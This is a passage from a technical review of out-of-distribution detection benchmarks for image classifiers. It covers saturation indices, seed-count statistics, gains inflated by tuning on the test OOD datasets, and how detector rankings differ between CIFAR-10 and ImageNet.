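2. Estimate the standard error of their difference. For accuracy on $n$ test items, the index uses $\text{SE}_\Delta = \sqrt{\big(s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)\big)/n^{0.5}}$.
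3. Compute $R = (s_1 - s_5)/\text{SE}_\Delta$ and $S = e^{-R^2}$.

Saturation is very high when the index is 0.9 or more, which requires the top five scores to lie within a third of a standard error of each other. It is very low when the index is below 0.01, where $R$ exceeds 2.1. The exponent is deliberately set to 0.5 so that very large test sets don't dominate the results. With this exponent, 9,000 images count as 95, which makes the standard error almost ten times larger.

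On OpenOOD's near-OOD sets, the best post-hoc detector in Zhang and colleagues' comparison is KNN, with an AUROC of 90.64%, and the fifth best is MSP, with 88.03%. If we treat AUROC like an accuracy on 9,000 images and take the square root of that number, about 95, as the sample size, $R$ is 0.58 and the index is 0.71, which counts as high saturation. With all 9,000 images as the sample size, $R$ is 5.7 and the index is practically zero. If we use the spread over three training runs instead, $R$ is about 14. The same five scores can therefore indicate high saturation or almost none, depending on how the error is estimated. In Akhtar and colleagues' own sensitivity test, changing the exponent on the sample size from 0.5 (the square root) to 1 kept the benchmarks in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18% of them stayed in the same category.

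Using a realistic standard error would also require new limits for the saturation categories. Among five equally good detectors with independent errors, the best and worst measured scores differ by about 1.6 standard errors on average. This gives a saturation index of 0.07, which counts as low saturation even though the benchmark cannot distinguish the five detectors.

Applying the index to OOD detection requires the top five detectors' scores under one protocol and an error estimate that covers both retraining and the shared test images. Akhtar and colleagues recommend bootstrap intervals or repeated runs for metrics that are not simple averages over test items, such as AUROC. Separate evidence about the ceiling is also needed. They distinguish saturation from stagnation, in which the top systems are indistinguishable but still below the ceiling. The index can't be used to make this distinction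 because it uses the best observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling. On CIFAR-10, better evidence comes from outlier training, which scores well above the post-hoc plateau on the same images.

### Is a 0.3-point gain over three seeds real?

Suppose a new post-hoc detector averages 0.3 points more than KNN on CIFAR-10's near-OOD sets over three training runs. Both detectors use the same three classifiers, so the relevant numbers are the three differences, one per classifier. If $s_D$ is their standard deviation, the 95% interval for the mean gain over $n$ seeds is

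$$0.3 \pm t_{n-1} \frac{s_D}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

For three seeds, $t_2$ is 4.30, much larger than the usual 1.96, because three differences give a poor estimate of their spread. If the differences are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 points, $s_D$ is 0.1 and the interval runs from 0.05 to 0.55, so the gain is probably real for classifiers trained this way. If they are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, the interval runs from −0.2 to 0.8 and the gain could be noise, even though the new detector scored higher with every seed. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses only the signs and ranks of the differences, can't reach p < 0.05 with three seeds, because its smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.25. With five seeds the minimum is 0.0625, as *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026) points out, so getting below 0.05 takes at least six.

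*Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* (2026) reports such an interval. One variant's accuracy was 0.10 points higher than another's over three seeds, with an interval from −0.62 to 0.82, which implies an $s_D$ of 0.29.

The number of seeds needed depends mostly on $s_D$:

| $s_D$ | 95% interval with three seeds | Seeds needed if the measured gain stays at 0.3 | Seeds needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.3 |
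|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | ±0.25 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.2 | ±0.50 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.3 | ±0.75 | 7 | 10 |
| 0.5 | ±1.24 | 14 | 24 |

Researchers should use the last column for planning, since the measured gain will itself vary. KNN's AUROC has a standard deviation of about 0.2 points over OpenOOD's training runs. If the new detector varies as much, $s_D$ is 0.28 when the two vary independently and 0.2 when their correlation is 0.5. Six to ten seeds would then usually be enough. A method that changes the training can't share classifiers with its baseline, so researchers testing one should plan for the independent case, with about nine runs each for the method and the baseline. They should also fix the number of seeds in advance, because adding seeds until the result becomes significant makes false positives more likely.

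However, all the runs use the same test images. For a single classifier and one OOD set, if the two detectors' AUROC estimates have a correlation of 0.8 across samples of images, the difference in AUROC has an interval of about ±0.3 points from the choice of test images alone. Averaging over more classifiers reduces only the part of this error that differs between them, so reducing the rest requires more test images.

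## Gains that disappear on an unseen out-of-distribution dataset

A gain can be far larger than the noise and still depend on the OOD dataset that produced it. When researchers fit a score to OOD images, the score picks up any difference between those images and the ID images, including differences peculiar to that dataset. For instance, a score that responds to digit strokes will flag SVHN's house numbers but won't be any better at flagging an apple. Testing the score on other SVHN images can rule out memorisation of individual images, but it won't reveal this dependence on digits because those images contain digits too.

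A score fitted to one OOD dataset can do worse than chance on another. Suppose ID images have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 in each of two feature directions. OOD datasets A and B have the same spread, but A has its mean at (1.5, 2) and B at (1.5, −2). The best linear score for A points towards (1.5, 2) and reaches $d' = 2.5$, an AUROC of 96%, even on new images from A. On B, the same score has $d' = -0.7$ and an AUROC of 31%. A score that used only the first direction, where A and B have the same mean, would have an AUROC of 86% on both.

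### Tuning on the test datasets

Researchers routinely tuned early detectors on images from the same datasets they later used to test them. ODIN, which Liang and colleagues proposed in 2017, divides the logits by a temperature before the softmax and shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the top probability. They tried 210 combinations of temperature and shift size on 1,000 images from each OOD test set, and kept the combination with the lowest FPR95 for that set.

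They also tried tuning on one dataset and testing on another, and concluded that the choice of tuning images "appears to be unimportant". Their CIFAR-10 results on cropped LSUN scenes are less reassuring. These are the FPR95 values:

| Network | MSP | ODIN, tuned on cropped LSUN | ODIN, tuned on another dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 39.3 | 8.1 | 13.8 |
| WideResNet | 35.0 | 21.8 | 28.1 to 31.3 |

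Most of the improvement remains on the DenseNet, but roughly half to three quarters of it disappears on the WideResNet. The other photographic test sets lose at most about three points on the WideResNet, unless the tuning images come from cropped LSUN. So the loss depends on how much the tuning dataset differs from the test dataset.

The multi-layer Mahalanobis score has more parameters to fit because each layer it uses needs a weight. Lee and colleagues fitted these weights by logistic regression on 1,000 images from each pair of ID and OOD datasets. Because a user may have no OOD images, they also fitted the weights using adversarial images, which are ID images with small pixel changes that mislead the classifier. With these weights, a ResNet-34's AUROC, averaged over SVHN, TinyImageNet and LSUN, fell from 99.4% to 98.0% for CIFAR-10 and from 98.3% to 84.9% for CIFAR-100. A DenseNet's AUROC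 fell much less. Dataset recognition may not explain the whole drop, since adversarial images may also be poor substitutes for photographs of unfamiliar things.

*A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (Shafaei, Schmidt and Little, 2018) objected that the outliers available for training may differ from those in the application. It proposed a test that uses one ID dataset, one OOD dataset for fitting and a different OOD dataset for testing. Other work, such as *Generalized ODIN* (2020), sought detectors that need no OOD data.

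In OpenOOD, Zhang and colleagues tune on 20 TinyImageNet classes that don't appear in the test sets. The test classes are therefore new, but one of the six out-of-distribution test sets for CIFAR-10 still comes from TinyImageNet.

Some researchers still tune detectors on the out-of-distribution data they are testing. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) reports each detector at the settings that scored best on each type of image artefact, averaged over 25 seeds. The paper justifies this as fairer because AUROC can vary greatly with the settings. The concern is valid, since default settings usually suit classifiers with a standard training recipe and can bias a comparison on others, as Krumpl and colleagues point out. But the best settings for a known artefact give an optimistic estimate of performance on an unknown one.

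### Holding out the whole dataset

Lee and Kang measured how much of a fitted gain remains on an unseen dataset. They used 11 public ImageNet classifiers and six CIFAR-100 architectures, training each architecture with three seeds. Their OOD data were OpenOOD's five ImageNet test sets and six CIFAR-100 test sets, with small changes to the CIFAR-100 sets.

They split the ID images into halves $A$ and $B$, and each OOD dataset $t$ into halves $t_a$ and $t_b$. Let $S_t$ be the score fitted on $A$ and $t_a$, and $S_{-t}$ the score fitted on $A$ and the first halves of all the other OOD datasets. For a random ID image $x$ from $B$ and a random OOD image $x'$ from $t_b$, the usual protocol gives the AUROC $w(t)$ and the held-out dataset test gives the AUROC $h(t)$:

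$$w(t) = P\big(S_t(x) > S_t(x')\big), \qquad h(t) = P\big(S_{-t}(x) > S_{-t}(x')\big)$$

$w(t)$ and $h(t)$ use the same ID images for fitting and the same images for testing. They differ only in whether the OOD images for fitting come from dataset $t$ or from all the other datasets. Lee and Kang call the average of $w(t) - h(t)$ over the datasets the inflation.

To judge what a fit adds, they needed a good score with nothing to tune. They take the squared Mahalanobis distances $d_c$ from an image to every class mean, using features of length one, and compute

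$$S_{\text{VarRatio}}(x) = \log \text{Var}_c\, d_c(x) - \log \min_c d_c(x).$$

(Lee and Kang use the opposite sign.) Kim and Yoon's MahaVar adds the same two quantities with a tunable weight, which VarRatio doesn't need. Multiplying the rescaled features by $\lambda$ multiplies the distances by $\lambda^2$ and their variance by $\lambda^4$, so every image's score shifts by the same constant and the ranking doesn't change.

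On CIFAR-100, VarRatio's average AUROC is 1.4 points above KNN's, even though Lee and Kang used the $k$ that worked best for KNN on the test sets. The advantage comes entirely from far-OOD sets, and KNN is better on near-OOD ones.

They then fitted a series of increasingly flexible scores. The simplest adjusts only MahaVar's constant. The next ones combine 13 summary values, such as the nearest class distance, the energy and the gap between the top two logits. The most flexible ones use the whole feature vector. These are the average AUROCs:

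| Fit | ImageNet, usual protocol | ImageNet, dataset held out | CIFAR-100, usual protocol | CIFAR-100, dataset held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (VarRatio) | 89.13 | 89.13 | 80.84 | 80.84 |
| One constant | 89.91 | 89.39 | 82.28 | 80.75 |
| 13 summary values, linear | 92.09 | 90.15 | 85.23 | 80.42 |
| 13 summary values, neural network | 93.37 | 89.84 | 87.62 | 79.77 |
| All features, linear | 98.91 | 91.65 | 94.51 | 74.70 |
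| All features, neural network | 99.08 | 91.41 | 94.21 | 74.54 |

On ImageNet, the full linear map appears to gain 9.8 points over VarRatio, but the gain falls to 2.5 points on an unseen out-of-distribution dataset. On CIFAR-100, it appears to gain 13.7 points but scores 6.1 points below the unfitted baseline on unseen data.

The differences are even larger in FPR95. On ImageNet, the linear map's FPR95 rises from 5.0% under the usual protocol to 35.3% on an unseen dataset, compared with 41.7% for VarRatio. On CIFAR-100, it rises from 26.2% to 79.8%, compared with 72.7% for VarRatio. A user who set a threshold expecting the 26.2% rate would let through about three times as many OOD images as expected.

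### Class distances with and without their names

Ordinary overfitting from too many parameters can't explain most of the inflation. Lee and Kang kept the same 13 summary values as input to the ImageNet classifiers but increased the number of parameters from 13 to about 540,000. Inflation rose only from 1.9 to 3.6 points, and the held-out AUROC barely moved. When they replaced the summary values with 13 random directions in feature space, inflation was 10.9 points for a linear fit with 13 parameters.

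Their explanation is that the random directions reveal which classes an image is close to. Suppose images from one OOD dataset tend to have squared distances of 4, 6 and 9 to the dog, cat and truck means, while images from another tend to have 9, 6 and 4. A linear fit on the first dataset can learn that images near the dog class are likely to be OOD, which doesn't help on the second. Sorting each list from smallest to largest gives 4, 6 and 9 for both datasets, so the fit has to rely on something they have in common.

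Lee and Kang tested this with the complete list of class distances plus the squared length of the feature vector. The inflation was 8.3 points on ImageNet and 16.8 on CIFAR-100 with the distances in class order, but fell to 3.1 and 6.8 when they were sorted. It was higher without sorting on all 17 networks.

Sorting hides the class names, but it also puts the nearest distance in a fixed position, where a linear fit can give it its own weight. The comparison is therefore not quite as clean as Lee and Kang suggest. More inflation also doesn't always mean a worse detector. On unseen ImageNet datasets, the unsorted version scored 90.1% and the sorted version 88.9%, although other ways of fitting reversed this order. On CIFAR-100, the sorted version scored higher, 80.0% to 76.1%.

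For a linear score, a short formula gives the size of the inflation. Let $\Delta_t$ be the difference between the mean of OOD dataset $t$ and the ID mean, and $\bar{\Delta}$ the average of this difference over the other OOD datasets. Measure lengths and angles after rescaling the features by their covariance, so that lengths are in standard deviations. A fit on $t$ points along $\Delta_t$ and achieves $d' = \lVert \Delta_t \rVert$. A fit on the others points along $\bar{\Delta}$ and achieves $\lVert \Delta_t \rVert \cos\theta_t$, where $\theta_t$ is the angle between the two directions. The loss is

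$$d'_{\text{usual}} - d'_{\text{held out}} = \lVert \Delta_t \rVert (1 - \cos\theta_t).$$

In the two-dataset example, the length is 2.5 and the cosine is −0.28, so the gain falls from 2.5 to −0.7, a loss of $2.5 \times (1 + 0.28) = 3.2$. Lee and Kang's ImageNet measurements for 13 inputs show the same trade-off. The summary values have a length of 1.61 and a cosine of 0.89, which gives a predicted loss of 0.18, and the measured loss was 0.17. The random directions have a length of only 0.55, but their cosine is 0.40, which gives a larger predicted loss of 0.33, and the measured loss was 0.41.

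Predicted and measured inflation had a rank correlation of 0.97 across 274 combinations of network and input. The correlation is high partly because the formula must hold for linear scores if both groups of images have the same covariance. The formula also requires images from several OOD datasets, so anyone who can compute it could run the held-out test instead.

### One constant from a validation dataset

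When Lee and Kang followed OpenOOD's usual practice and chose one constant for MahaVar on a designated validation dataset, the average inflation was close to zero, at −0.02 points on ImageNet and 0.01 on CIFAR-100. When they chose the constant separately for each test dataset, the inflation was 0.5 points on ImageNet and 1.5 on CIFAR-100.

However, MahaVar had little advantage over VarRatio to lose. With the constant from the validation dataset, it scored 0.3 points higher on ImageNet and 0.1 lower on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 figure is an average over six architectures, across which the difference ranged from −1.2 to 0.5 points. The result also covers only one constant in one detector, so other constants may not transfer as well.

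### Noise, adversarial images and left-out classes

Artificial images might be a safer choice for tuning a detector if real OOD photographs tie it to their source. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, compared three substitutes on OpenOOD: random noise, adversarial images and left-out training classes. To test left-out classes, they removed one to five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, trained a classifier on the rest and treated the removed classes as OOD. They repeated this with ten random choices for each number of removed classes, tuned the detector on the results and applied it to the original classifier.

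These are the average AUROCs on CIFAR-10's near-OOD sets, with results from OpenOOD's own tuning on TinyImageNet classes for comparison. The VRA and PLF detectors reshape the activations, as ReAct does, but have more adjustable constants.

| Detector | Constants | Noise | Adversarial images | Left-out classes | TinyImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KNN | 1 | 90.4 | 90.4 | 90.5 | 90.6 |
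| ASH | 1 | 75.4 | 78.2 | 78.0 | 75.3 |
| VRA | 3 | 72.2 | 86.8 | 87.4 | 88.9 |
| PLF | 7 | 83.7 | 85.9 | 86.8 | 89.7 |

The choice of tuning data hardly matters for KNN, but VRA scores 17 points lower when tuned on noise. This is probably because many settings separate noise perfectly from photographs, so tuning on noise can't show which of them also work on apples and foxes. For a similar reason, Bitterwolf and colleagues leave synthetic images out of their average scores. They use them as pass-or-fail checks instead, and suggest failing any detector that accepts more than 10% of such images. For ODIN on the WideResNet, however, tuning on noise worked almost as well as tuning on photographs from another dataset.

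PLF does three points better with TinyImageNet classes than with left-out classes. Some of that gain could come from learning to recognise TinyImageNet, which is half of the near-OOD average. But PLF also does two points better on the far-OOD sets (92.7% against 90.6%), none of which come from TinyImageNet, so at least some of the benefit of real photographs carries over to new datasets, even with seven constants. This fits Lee and Kang's explanation, because PLF applies the same function to every activation, so it can't single out the features of a particular class.

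Lee and Kang also tried choosing MahaVar's constant using left-out CIFAR-100 classes. The chosen value varied about tenfold depending on which classes they left out, and the resulting detector scored lower than VarRatio.

### Objections to the held-out test

There seem to be no published replies to Lee and Kang yet, but their own additional experiments suggest one objection, that five or six OOD datasets are too few to learn what unfamiliar images have in common. With unsorted distances on CIFAR-100, the inflation fell from 25.9 points when the fit used one other dataset to 16.8 when it used five. On ImageNet, it fell from 13.7 with one to 8.3 with four. The inflation was still falling in both cases, so a fit on dozens of varied datasets might keep much more of its gain.

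The fitting method could also be better. Lee and Kang penalised large weights in their linear fits and chose the penalty's strength on images from the same datasets they used for fitting. Choosing it by leaving out one fitting dataset at a time would favour directions that transfer. Using a fixed penalty instead of a chosen one raised the inflation for unsorted distances on ImageNet from 8.3 points to 13.8. The low held-out scores therefore apply to these particular fits, and another fit may transfer better.

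Testing on an unseen dataset is appropriate when nobody knows what kinds of inputs the detector will encounter. But if a factory camera keeps photographing the same two kinds of foreign object, it needs a detector for exactly those objects, and the usual protocol is a good test of that.

### CIFAR-10 and the estimate of remaining room

Lee and Kang did not test CIFAR-10, but their explanation should apply to it, since a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 has the same 512 feature dimensions as the CIFAR-100 version and the OOD sets are nearly the same. A linear map on all the CIFAR-10 model's features would therefore probably lose much of its apparent gain on an unseen dataset, though how much is unknown. Because CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, different OOD datasets may more often fall near the same classes, which would reduce the inflation. The loss can also be hard to see, because AUROC shrinks both gains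 and losses near the top of its scale.

Fitting a detector on examples from the OOD test dataset can overstate how far post-hoc detectors could still improve. Suppose someone fits a linear map to CIFAR-10 features, using half of the CIFAR-100 images as OOD examples, and gets an AUROC of 97% on the other half. This would show that the features distinguish CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10, but not that a better post-hoc score could gain six points over the plateau near 90.6%. The fit used information about $p_{\text{out}}$ that a deployed detector lacks, and a detector might not find the right direction without seeing CIFAR-100 first. With CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset, the same reasoning would have predicted a gain of 13.7 points over VarRatio, but the fit scored lower than VarRatio on an unseen OOD dataset.

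Outlier exposure's near-OOD average of 94.82% calls for similar caution, because Zhang and colleagues took its training outliers from other ImageNet classes, and TinyImageNet also consists of ImageNet classes. To estimate the room for improvement on unfamiliar objects, one would have to fit on several OOD datasets and test on one from a different source. Even that could underestimate it, since a better fit might transfer further.

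## Comparing detectors across easy and hard datasets

An easy benchmark can rank detectors in the wrong order for a hard one. Liu and Qin compared thirteen existing detectors on OpenOOD's CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 and on an ImageNet ResNet-50. The best detector on CIFAR-10 was third from last on ImageNet. These are some of the AUROCs, averaged over all OOD sets, with each detector's rank among the thirteen:

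| Detector | CIFAR-10 | Rank | ImageNet | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KNN | 92.18 | 1 | 82.55 | 11 |
| ViM | 91.88 | 2 | 84.44 | 6 |
| MSP | 89.83 | 5 | 81.55 | 12 |
| ReAct | 89.32 | 7 | 87.15 | 3 |
| SCALE | 86.01 | 9 | 90.28 | 1 |
| ASH | 77.41 | 11 | 88.71 | 2 |

Across all thirteen detectors, the rank correlation between the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet results is 0.02, so a detector's rank on CIFAR-10 does not help predict its rank on ImageNet. None of the thirteen is in the top three on both datasets, but Liu and Qin's own detector, the proximity score with the norm filter, comes third on each.

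They attribute the reversal to what the detectors measure. KNN uses only how features cluster, while ASH and SCALE use the energy score, which also depends on feature length. Feature length carries almost no information on this CIFAR-10 network. But the network matters as well as the dataset. ASH reached 92.50% on a CIFAR-10 DenseNet-101, and on ImageNet it falls from 88.71% on the ResNet-50 to 56.57% on a Swin v2 transformer with the same OOD sets.

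Rankings on datasets of intermediate size seem to predict the ImageNet-1K ranking somewhat better. *Exploiting Local Flatness* lists a slightly different set of thirteen detectors on four ID datasets. The rank correlation with ImageNet-1K is −0.26 for CIFAR-10, 0.22 for CIFAR-100 and 0.40 for ImageNet-200. With only thirteen detectors, a correlation has to exceed about 0.56 to be significant, so the increase is suggestive at best. Even ImageNet-200, which uses the same OOD sets as ImageNet-1K, doesn't predict the order well.

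The same problem affects design choices for a detector. FOLD divides each feature vector by its length raised to a power between 0 (no normalisation) and 1 (full normalisation). On CIFAR-10, full normalisation is best, with an AUROC of 92.46% compared with 89.72% for none. On ImageNet-200, it lowers AUROC from 87.81% to 62.23%. Another choice was whether to measure curvature in the logits or in the features. The logits are slightly better on CIFAR-10 (92.52% to 92.46%), but the features are 2.3 points better on ImageNet-200 and 1.6 points better on ImageNet-1K. Someone who developed FOLD on CIFAR-10 alone would have chosen full normalisation, despite its much lower score on ImageNet-200, and would have had no reason to choose the features.

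### What an average over datasets hides

Papers often summarise such results with one average over the ID datasets. If two detectors differ by $\delta_1$ points on one dataset and $\delta_2$ on another, their averages differ by $(\delta_1 + \delta_2)/2$. The dataset with the larger difference therefore determines which detector has the higher average.

FOLD averages 87.20% over the four datasets, 0.97 points above KNN's 86.23%. It gains 0.27 points on CIFAR-10, 0.28 on CIFAR-100, 0.13 on ImageNet-200 and 3.19 on ImageNet-1K, so more than 80% of the total gain comes from ImageNet-1K. FOLD combined with ReAct beats plain ReAct by 1.63 points on average, but the largest share of that gain, almost half, comes from CIFAR-10.

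Leading detectors tend to score close together on an easy dataset, but a detector that fails there can score far below them, so the overall spread isn't always smaller than on a hard dataset. In Liu and Qin's comparison, ASH is 7.2 points better than MSP on ImageNet but 12.4 points worse on CIFAR-10, so MSP has the higher average. ViM and SCALE have nearly equal averages (88.16% and 88.15%), but one is 5.9 points better on CIFAR-10 and the other is 5.8 points better on ImageNet, so the averages are a poor guide to choosing between them for either dataset.

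Averaging ranks instead of scores keeps one large difference from dominating the average, but a lead of 0.03 points then counts as much as a lead of ten points. It can also change which detector comes first. Among the thirteen existing detectors, ReAct has the highest average AUROC, at 88.24%, while ViM and NECO, another detector based on neural collapse, share the best average rank.

### Comparing gains of different sizes

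Suppose one method raises AUROC from 99.0% to 99.5% on an easy dataset and another raises it from 80% to 82% on a hard one. Which gain is larger depends on the scale:

| Scale | 99.0% to 99.5% | 80% to 82% |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC points gained | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Share of wrongly ordered pairs removed | 50% | 10% |
| Increase in $d'$ | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Fall in FPR95 under the normal model | 2.7 points | 3.8 points |

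AUROC points and FPR95 are useful for judging how many mistakes a method prevents. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, the first method rejects 27 more of every 1,000 OOD images on the easy dataset, and the second rejects 38 more on the hard dataset. The gain on the hard dataset is larger by this measure, although it is smaller in $d'$.

The share of errors removed shows how much of the remaining problem a method solves, but it is unreliable near the ceiling because some of the remaining errors may come from flaws in the test set. Raising AUROC from 99.0% to 99.5% appears to remove 50% of the errors. If stray ID images in the OOD test set limit AUROC to 99.8%, only 0.8 points were available, and the same gain removes 63% of the errors that could be removed.

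$d'$ is the best of these scales for comparing the strength of an added signal at different starting points, provided the scores are roughly normally distributed. It becomes unreliable near 100%, where a handful of images can change it substantially. Going from 99.98% to 99.99% adds 0.25 to $d'$, more than twice as much as going from 80% to 82%, and a perfect result makes $d'$ infinite.

Changing the scale can't undo a rank reversal, because all of these scales keep the order of AUROCs within a dataset. For example, KNN leads SCALE by about 0.48 in $d'$ on CIFAR-10 but trails it by about 0.51 on ImageNet.

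### What makes a dataset hard

More classes usually make detection harder. Zhang and colleagues tested the energy score on the same four far-OOD datasets with a ResNet-18 trained on either CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. It averaged 91.21% with CIFAR-10 and 79.77% with CIFAR-100. But the number of classes isn't the only difference, because CIFAR-100 also has a tenth as many training images per class, and classification accuracy falls from 95.06% to 77.25%.

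Accuracy affects AUROC directly. If $a$ is the share of ID images that the classifier gets right, then

$$\text{AUROC} = a \cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{correct}} + (1-a) \cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{incorrect}},$$

where the two terms on the right compare OOD images with correctly and incorrectly classified ID images. Krumpl and colleagues measured both terms on their 56 ImageNet ResNet-50s. The last two columns below use their averages to show what the formula gives at two levels of accuracy. GRAM is a 2020 detector that uses statistics of the activations in many layers.

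| Detector | Correct ID images | Incorrect ID images | All, at 95% accuracy | All, at 76% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.72 | 67.70 | 89.6 | 85.2 |
| KNN | 89.13 | 83.96 | 88.9 | 87.9 |
| GRAM | 89.67 | 89.66 | 89.7 | 89.7 |

MSP loses more than four points, while GRAM loses none. MSP also falls from slightly ahead of KNN to well behind it, although neither detector's performance changed on either kind of ID image. Real datasets differ in other ways too, and KNN is in fact ahead of MSP on CIFAR-10.

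Training a more accurate classifier doesn't necessarily improve detection. Among the 56 networks, average AUROC rose with accuracy (rank correlation 0.38) up to 76.19%, the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 recipe. Above that level, the correlation was −0.08. Many of the recipes above that level blend training images or soften labels, which raises accuracy but compresses the features and narrows the range of the top logits.

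The training recipe can reverse the ranking of two detectors even on CIFAR-10. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, trained ResNet-18s with and without Mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels. Mixup raised classification accuracy from 95.45% to 95.81%. On six far-OOD sets, however, it lowered detection performance from 94.53% to 83.48% for energy and from 93.41% to 87.82% for MSP, which put MSP ahead.

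The ImageNet ranking that opened this section also depends on the training recipe. Krumpl and colleagues found that ASH, SCALE and ReAct do best, or nearly so, on networks trained with the original ResNet-50 recipe, which are the ones usually used to test ImageNet detectors. SCALE still had the best average rank over all 56 networks, 5.15 out of 21, so its lead doesn't come only from that choice of network. GRAM came second at 6.54, and its AUROC fell by only 1.7 points on average when the recipe changed. When Krumpl and colleagues left out the near-OOD sets, on which all detectors struggle, the interaction between network and detector accounted for 33% of the variance in AUROC, up from 21%.

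The choice of OOD images can matter as much as everything on the ID side, and it can make ImageNet either an easy or a hard dataset. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested EVA02-L, a large pretrained transformer with 91.5% ImageNet accuracy, on fifteen OOD sets and took the best of 21 detectors for each. AUROC ranged from 99.8% on iNaturalist's plants to 83.3% on IN1k-OOD, a set of 50,000 images, and FPR95 ranged from 1.2% to 65.0%.

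Some of the measured difficulty comes from errors in the test set. The audit by Bitterwolf and colleagues implies that detectors responding only to what an image shows can score at most 79.2% on SSB-hard. SCALE is already close to that limit at 77.34%. EVA02-L scores 92.7%, well above it, which suggests that it partly detects which of the two collections an image came from.

### New classes and new styles

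A detector may flag an image because its class or its style is new. To isolate new classes, *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) introduced a test set of images from ImageNet categories outside the usual 1,000. It compared this set with ImageNet-R, which consists of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar classes. Energy, ViM and ReAct detected the renditions more easily than the new classes, even when both were at a similar visual distance from ImageNet. MSP showed less of this tendency.

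In one example, the energy, ViM and ReAct detectors all gave a familiar image a higher score than 99% of the images from new classes. After a modest change in its appearance that did not alter the classifier's prediction, the image scored higher than 83.7% of them with energy, but only about 61% with ViM and ReAct.

Flagging renditions may be useful if the detector is meant to warn of classifier errors, because a new style often makes the classifier less accurate. If the detector is meant to find new classes, flagged renditions are false alarms. OpenOOD has a separate test for finding new classes, in which Zhang and colleagues add corrupted images, renditions and newly collected photographs to the in-distribution set. All the detectors they tried did considerably worse on that test.

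Wang and colleagues examined new classes and new styles separately at a larger scale. They tested new classes with the Semantic Shift Benchmark, which divides unseen classes into easy and hard. They tested new styles with ImageNet-R and with ImageNet-C, which contains blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted images. The table compares ordinary training with outlier exposure (OE), using outliers from either Places or YFCC15M, a collection of 15 million web photographs. The networks are ResNet-50s, and the score is the largest logit.

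| Test | Ordinary training | OE with Places | OE with YFCC15M |
|---|---|---|---|
| New ImageNet classes, easy | 80.28 | 82.42 | 79.37 |
| New ImageNet classes, hard | 75.05 | 75.58 | 72.55 |
| New bird species, easy | 88.29 | 79.16 | 75.19 |
| New bird species, hard | 79.33 | 73.83 | 70.28 |
| ImageNet-R | 86.71 | 80.53 | 82.01 |
| ImageNet-C | 67.92 | 61.77 | 64.12 |

On CIFAR-10, outlier exposure (OE) with 300,000 random images raised the same score from 94.38% to 98.58% on far-OOD sets. At the larger scale, it helps slightly in two of these tests with Places and makes every other result worse.

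Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely the outliers resemble the test images. They found the nearest neighbours of CIFAR-10's OOD images among the outliers, but did not consistently find this for the large datasets. OE also did worse on CIFAR-10 when they replaced the 300,000 images with YFCC15M. OE therefore looks more general on CIFAR-10 than it is, because a moderate number of random photographs covers most of what the far-OOD sets contain. No comparable collection exists for everything an ImageNet classifier might be given.

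Rozumnyi and colleagues built Fi-ImageNet-1k from mislabelled ImageNet validation images. Its OOD images come from the same source as the ID images, which avoids most differences in style. With EVA02-L, the best FPR95 is 65.0% on this set, compared with 18.8% on ImageNet-OOD and 16.9% on NINCO. Not all of that gap is due to style, because the OOD images are also unusually close to the ID classes. More than half of the 655 images show a close relative of the class they were originally labelled as, such as a different breed or a sister species.

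The features of a pretrained model can separate most of these images if the detector has the right class names to compare them with. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested SigLIP 2, a model trained to match images with text. With only the names of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, its best FPR95 was 71.8%. It fell to 51.3% when a language model supplied names of near relatives for each class, and to 6.0% when the list contained the actual names of the OOD objects. A real detector would not have those names in advance, but the result shows that most of the errors came from names missing from the list.

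A set of 655 images is enough to show that a test is hard but not to rank similar detectors. The choice of OOD images alone gives FPR95 a 95% interval of up to ±3.9 points, while the best and second-best detectors on a ResNet-50 were 2.1 points apart.

### A benchmark with three distances and tied winners

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier designed a benchmark to find out when each kind of detector works. They tested 22 detectors with CIFAR-10, SuperCIFAR-100, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet as the in-distribution datasets. They ran the detectors on VGG-13s trained in three ways and on fine-tuned vision transformers, with five seeds for each combination of network and training method.

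Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier grouped the OOD sets by how far each lies from the ID images in CLIP's feature space. Two of their four measures compare the overall distributions of image features. The third uses the angle to the nearest class centre, and the fourth uses the similarity to the text of the class names. A clustering algorithm then sorts the sets into near, mid and far. The order was mostly the same across three versions of CLIP, except on the text measure, so they never use that measure alone.

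Whether an OOD dataset counts as near, mid or far depends on the ID dataset. SVHN, for example, is mid for the CIFAR datasets and far for TinyImageNet. These groups also don't match OpenOOD's terms, because all six OOD sets (SVHN, Textures, Places365, iSUN and two versions of LSUN) belong to the older far-OOD suite for CIFAR-10. Results for the near group are therefore little evidence of how well a detector separates similar classes, such as foxes and dogs.

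The OOD test compares OOD images only with ID images that the classifier labels correctly, so flagging the classifier's mistakes on ID images doesn't raise a detector's OOD score. A separate test measures how well each detector finds those mistakes. The OOD results therefore don't describe a deployed system, which also has to deal with misclassified ID images.

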